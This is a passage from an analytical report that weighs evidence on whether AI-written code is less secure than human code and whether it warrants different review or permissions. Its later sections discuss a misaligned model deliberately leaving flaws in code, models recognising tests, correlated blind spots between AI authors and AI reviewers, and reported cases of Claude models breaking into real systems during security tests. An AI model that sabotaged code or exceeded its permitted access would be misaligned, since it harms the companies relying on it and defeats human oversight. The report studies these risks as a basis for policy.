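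Results vary far more between types of weakness than between models. Veracode reports that the models avoided SQL injection 83% of the time but cross-site scripting only 15% of the time. Cross-site scripting lets text from one visitor run as code in another visitor's browser. If the shop asked a typical model to write a page that displays product reviews, it should worry more about cross-site scripting than SQL injection.

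Veracode's 56% pass rate doesn't mean that 44% of AI-written code is insecure, because Veracode chose tasks where a security weakness was possible, and most functions carry no such risk. It also tested the models without tools, human review or instructions to write secure code. Most importantly, it gave the tasks only to models. If professional programmers passed 80% of them under the same conditions, the results would be a strong argument for stricter rules on AI-written code, but a human pass rate of 45% would support letting models write more.

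CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI authorship with 150 that didn't, which it treated as human-written. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request, about 1.7 times the other group's 6.45.

Press reports give different ratios of security issues in AI-written code to those in human-written code. TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output* gives 1.57, Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* gives about 1.5, and other accounts give 2.74. The largest figure comes from CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), which reports that security issues were "up to 2.74×" higher. "Up to" indicates that this is the largest increase for any one kind of security issue. The ratio for security issues overall is 1.57, which fits the range of 1.5 to 2 in CodeRabbit's press release.

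Even the 1.57 figure could be too low or too high. CodeRabbit acknowledges that it couldn't confirm who wrote each pull request and assumed that a person wrote any without signs of AI. Some of the human group is probably AI code, which would make the true difference larger, if there is one. But CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request rather than per line, so authors who submit longer changes will tend to have more issues counted against them. In a small sample from the census, OpenHands' commits added a median of 52 lines and human commits 28. If AI pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample were longer by a similar factor, they would not have more security issues per line than human ones.

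CodeRabbit's categories are also broad. Help Net Security reports 240 "critical" issues per 100 human pull requests. The average human contribution to an open-source project is unlikely to contain more than two critical faults, so "critical" here must mean something milder than it does in a CVE.

### Why the studies disagree

These studies can all be roughly right, because they measured code at different stages and counted different things as failures.

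| Study | Had anyone checked the AI code? | What counted against it | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues | No | A scanner warning | Worse in Python and Java, mixed in C |
| Sajadi and colleagues | No | A new flaw that a researcher judged plausible | Much worse for Llama 3.3, about level for GPT-5.4 nano |
| Veracode | No | A known weakness in a task that invited it | No human comparison |
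| CodeRabbit | Perhaps the person who submitted it | An issue from an automated reviewer | Worse |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Often, before merging | A revert, or a person's later bug fix | Better for Claude Code and Aider, mixed for OpenHands |

The models look better where somebody had probably checked their code than where nobody had. Review could produce this pattern even if models write worse drafts than people do. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 functions written by a model have a flaw, compared with 55 of every 1,000 written by people. If engineers read the model's functions more suspiciously and catch half of the flaws, 40 remain. If they catch only a fifth of the flaws in their colleagues' functions, 44 remain, so the merged AI code is slightly safer. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody has measured these detection rates.

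Differences in the tasks could also produce the pattern. Developers choose what to give an agent, and they may keep the difficult work for themselves. The census compares commits within the same projects but doesn't match them by difficulty. If Claude Code corrects a spelling mistake in an error message while an engineer rewrites the login system, the engineer's commit is more likely to be reverted because the task is harder.

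Improta and colleagues avoid that problem by matching each function with others written for the same purpose, but their comparison is unfair to the models in another way. The person who wrote the original function knew the rest of the project. For example, they could know that a file name was safe to use because another part of the program had already checked it. The models were given only a short description, typically 25 to 40 words, and none of the surrounding code. Today's coding agents can read the whole project before they write anything, so this disadvantage is smaller for them.

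The age of the models also explains some of the disagreement. The worst results come from gpt-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.3, which no team would now choose for important work. The results for GPT-5.4 nano and Opus 4.8 are closer to the human ones, apart from Opus 4.8's Python. But Veracode's scores have barely changed, so we can't assume that models write more secure code as they become better programmers. Even the newest models in these studies now have stronger successors, which none of the studies includes.

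The evidence suggests that a model's unreviewed draft has been somewhat more likely than a person's code to contain a security weakness, at least in Python and Java, and especially where the program handles text from outside. There is no good evidence that AI code is either less or more secure than human code once a careful team has merged it.

### What this means for merged AI code

The results are a good reason to check a model's code for security before merging it. A reviewer of Python or Java from a model should pay particular attention to injection flaws, hardcoded passwords and leftover debugging features. In C, memory errors deserve attention whoever wrote the code. The shop's query checker handles text that outsiders can influence, and models have done worst compared with people on that kind of code. The engineer who approves the checker should therefore test it with hostile queries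 as well as read it.

These results are a much weaker reason to decide what code may do based on who wrote it. In the paired study, about 92% of GPT's Python functions and 94% of people's had no findings. If the shop knows only that a model wrote a function, it knows very little about whether that function is safe. It would learn more from knowing which model. In Java, DeepSeek had findings in 19.56% of its functions and Qwen in 6.14%, a larger difference than the one between Qwen and people. A rule that put all AI-written code in one category would treat Qwen the same as DeepSeek and differently from people, even though Qwen and people had nearly equal results in Python.

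Tests for weaknesses common in model-written code are also worth running on human-written code, where Semgrep found more than two thousand instances of command injection.

### What this means for run-time code

Nobody reviews the code a model writes at run time, so the studies of unreviewed drafts are relevant here and the reassuring results from the census don't apply. A low revert rate for Claude Code's commits doesn't show that Claude's Python scripts can safely run in an environment that holds the database password.

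But even the studies of drafts asked models for functions and fixes that somebody would keep, not for a query to answer one customer's question. None of the studies gave the models malicious instructions, so the results measure accidental mistakes. The main reasons to confine run-time code are prompt injection and the lack of review, which would still apply if a study found that models program better than people.

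Some weaknesses matter less in a script that runs once than in merged code. A command injection flaw in the query checker could go unexploited for months until an attacker found the right input. The same flaw in a ten-line script is dangerous only if the data the script processes contains an attack, and even then a good sandbox limits the damage. A scanner wouldn't usually report a missing `WHERE` clause in the shop's queries, because the query would still be valid SQL and might be what the developer wanted in another program.

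### Did anyone test scaffolding?

None of these studies tested scaffolding as a separate category. The functions in the paired study come from various open-source projects, and the researchers examined each one without the program around it. SWE-bench consists of Python projects such as the web framework Django and the testing tool pytest. OpenHands and the other agent systems wrote fixes for those projects, but nobody examined the agent systems' own code. The census and CodeRabbit's sample may well include some scaffolding, but neither has separate results for it.

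This matters because scaffolding often fails in ways these methods would miss. The flaws in AWS's, Google's and Vercel's tools let a program run a tool without a genuine request from the model or approval from a person. Each involved a missing or faulty check on who made the request. A scanner that analyzes one function at a time usually can't determine whether another part of the program was supposed to make that check. LangChain's flaw depended on how its saving and loading code worked together.

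The Vibe Security Radar can't fill the gap, because it has no matching set of flaws that people introduced. So the shop can find published figures on how often models and people leave command injection in a Python function, but none on whether models or people are more likely to get a query checker wrong.

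## Shared mistakes, intent and responsibility

Even if somebody ran the missing study and found that models and people get query checkers wrong equally often, three arguments for treating their code differently would remain. A single model may repeat one mistake in everything it writes, it might write a flaw on purpose, and nobody can sack or sue it afterwards.

### One blind spot, three safeguards

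The shop might use the same model to write its queries, write the query checker, and review the checker before the merge. If that model tends to overlook what an `OR` does to a customer filter, it may write a query with that mistake. The checker will let the query through, and the review will have missed the flaw in the checker. The shop would think it had several chances to catch the mistake when it had only one.

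Suppose one checker in ten has a serious flaw and a reviewer misses one flaw in ten. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the author's mistakes, one checker in a hundred is merged with a serious flaw. If the flaws the reviewer misses are exactly the ones the author makes, one in ten is merged with a serious flaw, the same as with no review.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

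Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the million tests.

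To find out how often two or more programs should fail together by chance, they used each program's own failure rate:

```text
P0    = chance that no program fails on a given test
P1    = chance that exactly one program fails
Pmore = 1 - P0 - P1     (two or more fail together)
```

For these programs, `Pmore` is about 126 in a million. In the experiment, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of those tests.

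About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. Different backgrounds didn't prevent this, since the shared faults involved students from both universities. Experience didn't prevent it either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

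Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small problem, and that N-version programming might still be useful, though less reliable than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it.

### Do models share more mistakes than people?

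*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, using AI agents instead of students. The 69 attempts covered five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes in the next million tests.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students, but this doesn't show that the agents' mistakes were more varied. Among the agents' programs in Pascal, the language the students used, shared failures were 155 times the expected number. The ratio also rises by itself as programs improve, because the expected number of coincidences falls faster than the number of failures.

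The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification requires. This check needs the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Two faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) when they came from the same coding tool and in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) when they came from different tools, so changing the tool helped only a little.

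Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. About two thirds of the pairs of faulty solutions failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. The proportion was higher for unusual inputs, such as the largest value a problem allows, and security flaws tend to involve such inputs.

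They also simulated a majority vote among five solutions. Voting raised the proportion of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five solutions came from one model, that share was 24%. Asking for a more creative solution made almost no difference, so giving the same model a new prompt probably doesn't provide an independent second opinion. No combination of models did better than the best single model.

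Most of the twelve models were small or old, and none was a leading model of 2026. It's unclear which way stronger models would change the result. Nogueira and colleagues found that their better models failed in more distinctive ways, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which relied largely on multiple-choice questions, found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, as did models from the same developer.

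The overlap in models' errors looks worse outside programming. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, though that range comes from earlier research on different questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of that agreement is inevitable, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. But a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly.

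### Models that like their own work

A reviewer that shares the author's blind spot is even less reliable if it also prefers the author's style. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that grade answers about images and found that every one favoured its own output to some degree, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. In nine of twelve pairings within the Qwen family, the grading model favoured the other Qwen model's output.

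Unlike an answer about an image, a program either passes its tests or doesn't. But *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of models that judge code, also lists the danger that a judge may favour code that resembles what its own model family writes.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) gives a simple way to measure a model's bias toward its own code. Suppose a model judges ten functions it wrote, of which five pass their tests, and it approves eight. Its bias is (8 − 5) / 10, or +0.3. If the same model scores +0.1 on functions that people wrote, it overrates both, but its own code more. The shop could calculate this for its own reviewer, using code whose flaws it already knows.

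### Varying the reviewer

People share mistakes too, as Knight and Leveson's students did, and a team can choose its reviewers. In the agents' version of the experiment, voting among three programs cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million, even though the failures were far from independent. A second model from another company is therefore worth having, but the team shouldn't count it as a fully independent reviewer.

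Checks of a different kind should do better. A database account that can read only customer 8812's rows won't return other customers' rows, even if the query contains an `OR` that would otherwise include them. Priya may well miss something when she reads the checker, but she is probably less likely than a second copy of the model to miss what the first copy missed.

So the argument supports different review, not different permissions. The rule about review depends on whether the author and the reviewer are the same, not on whether the author is a model. Neither Priya nor Claude should be the only reviewer of a checker they wrote. The rule matters more for models because companies can break it without noticing, by buying two products that run on the same model.

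### Could a model do it on purpose?

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, might deliberately leave a flaw in the query checker. Equal defect rates wouldn't show that model-written code is as trustworthy as human-written code, because a deliberate flaw can do far more damage than an accidental one.

The best public evidence on whether a developer can rule this out concerns Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, widespread misalignment in the company's models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that this edition raised the rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

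METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

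METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had already warned that misaligned reasoning might not show up in the evaluations, though it agreed that the risk from two earlier models was low. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, METR was confident partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

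These reviews rate the risk of catastrophe, so a low rating doesn't show that a model would never write a weak query checker for an online shop. The reviews show that a leading developer can't yet prove its models have good intentions, but they aren't evidence that models are sabotaging code. They also show that the most reassuring fact, the models' limited ability, will become less reassuring as the models improve.

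### Hostile people and hostile models

People can be hostile too, as the xz backdoor showed when a contributor planted it after two years of good work. But the risks from people and models differ, and not all of the differences favour people.

An employer can check an engineer's identity and references, but a developer can examine a model much more thoroughly, by running the same test thousands of times and reading nearly everything the model has written. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, prompted by four cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The search found the same four cases again and no others as serious. But Claude did the second stage of the search, so a blind spot in Claude could have affected both the conduct and the investigation.

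Motive is easier to judge in people than in models. An engineer who sells a password wants money, has a grudge or is afraid of somebody, and the prospect of prison deters most people. With a model, it can be hard to say what happened even when the whole transcript is available. In the four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. According to a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were best explained by the configuration and not by misaligned goals, then walked the letter back.

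Scale is probably the strongest argument against trusting models. A dishonest engineer can harm their own company, but a popular model that tended to weaken access checks would weaken them at every company that used it, all in the same month. However, one company that caught the model doing this could warn the others, whereas a company that catches a dishonest engineer learns nothing about the next one.

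None of this justifies giving AI-written code different permissions, since least privilege already limits code to what its job requires, however honest its author. But doubts about intent do support reviewing AI-written code differently in the few places where a deliberate flaw would do serious harm. In those places, someone other than the model should read the code and ask what a hostile author could have gained from it. The xz maintainer would have had to read Jia Tan's work the same way to catch the backdoor.

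### Someone to answer for it

When the query checker fails, the shop can ask Priya why she wrote it that way. She may remember that she left out a case because another component handled it. A model will also give a reason if asked, but a new session usually has only the code and any notes to go on, so the reason may be a guess. Priya's memory of a module from 2019 may not be much better. The main difference is that she has a job and a reputation to lose.

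The usual reply is that people and companies can be responsible for code they didn't write. Under the Linux kernel's rules, whoever submits a patch takes full responsibility for it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a company sells an agent that destroys a customer's family photographs, it can't escape liability by pointing out that a model wrote the faulty line. The European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025.

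The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses or a breach of privacy alone, so it wouldn't help a customer whose charges the shop's agent had shown to a stranger. It also exempts open-source software developed outside a business. Open-source licences commonly disclaim liability as well, so the shop may have no claim against the people who wrote its database library.

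### Signing for code nobody has read

Making a person responsible for code does more good before a failure than after it, because it gives her a reason to read the code carefully. She can do so only if she has time, and she may have less of it if merges increase as they have at Anthropic.

Anthropic's search of its transcripts gives an idea of the scale, although it covered records of what models did, not code awaiting a merge. An automatic filter reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million for closer review. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read those, and Claude read them instead. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only when it was gathering material for METR.

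These figures suggest that a rule requiring a human signature on every change could fail without anyone noticing, although none of them measures how many flaws a busy reviewer misses in a pull request. If Priya approves forty changes a day, the shop can hold her responsible for the query checker, but there may be nobody there who understands it.

The argument from responsibility therefore supports requiring, as part of review, that a named person understand code well enough to defend it before it goes into a trusted position. Model-written code will fail this requirement more often, because a person can now submit code without having thought it through, but a hand-written module whose author left years ago can fail it too. The argument also applies to permissions for code that a model writes at run time. Nobody can answer for a query the model has not yet written, so responsibility falls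 on whoever decided what the database account may read.
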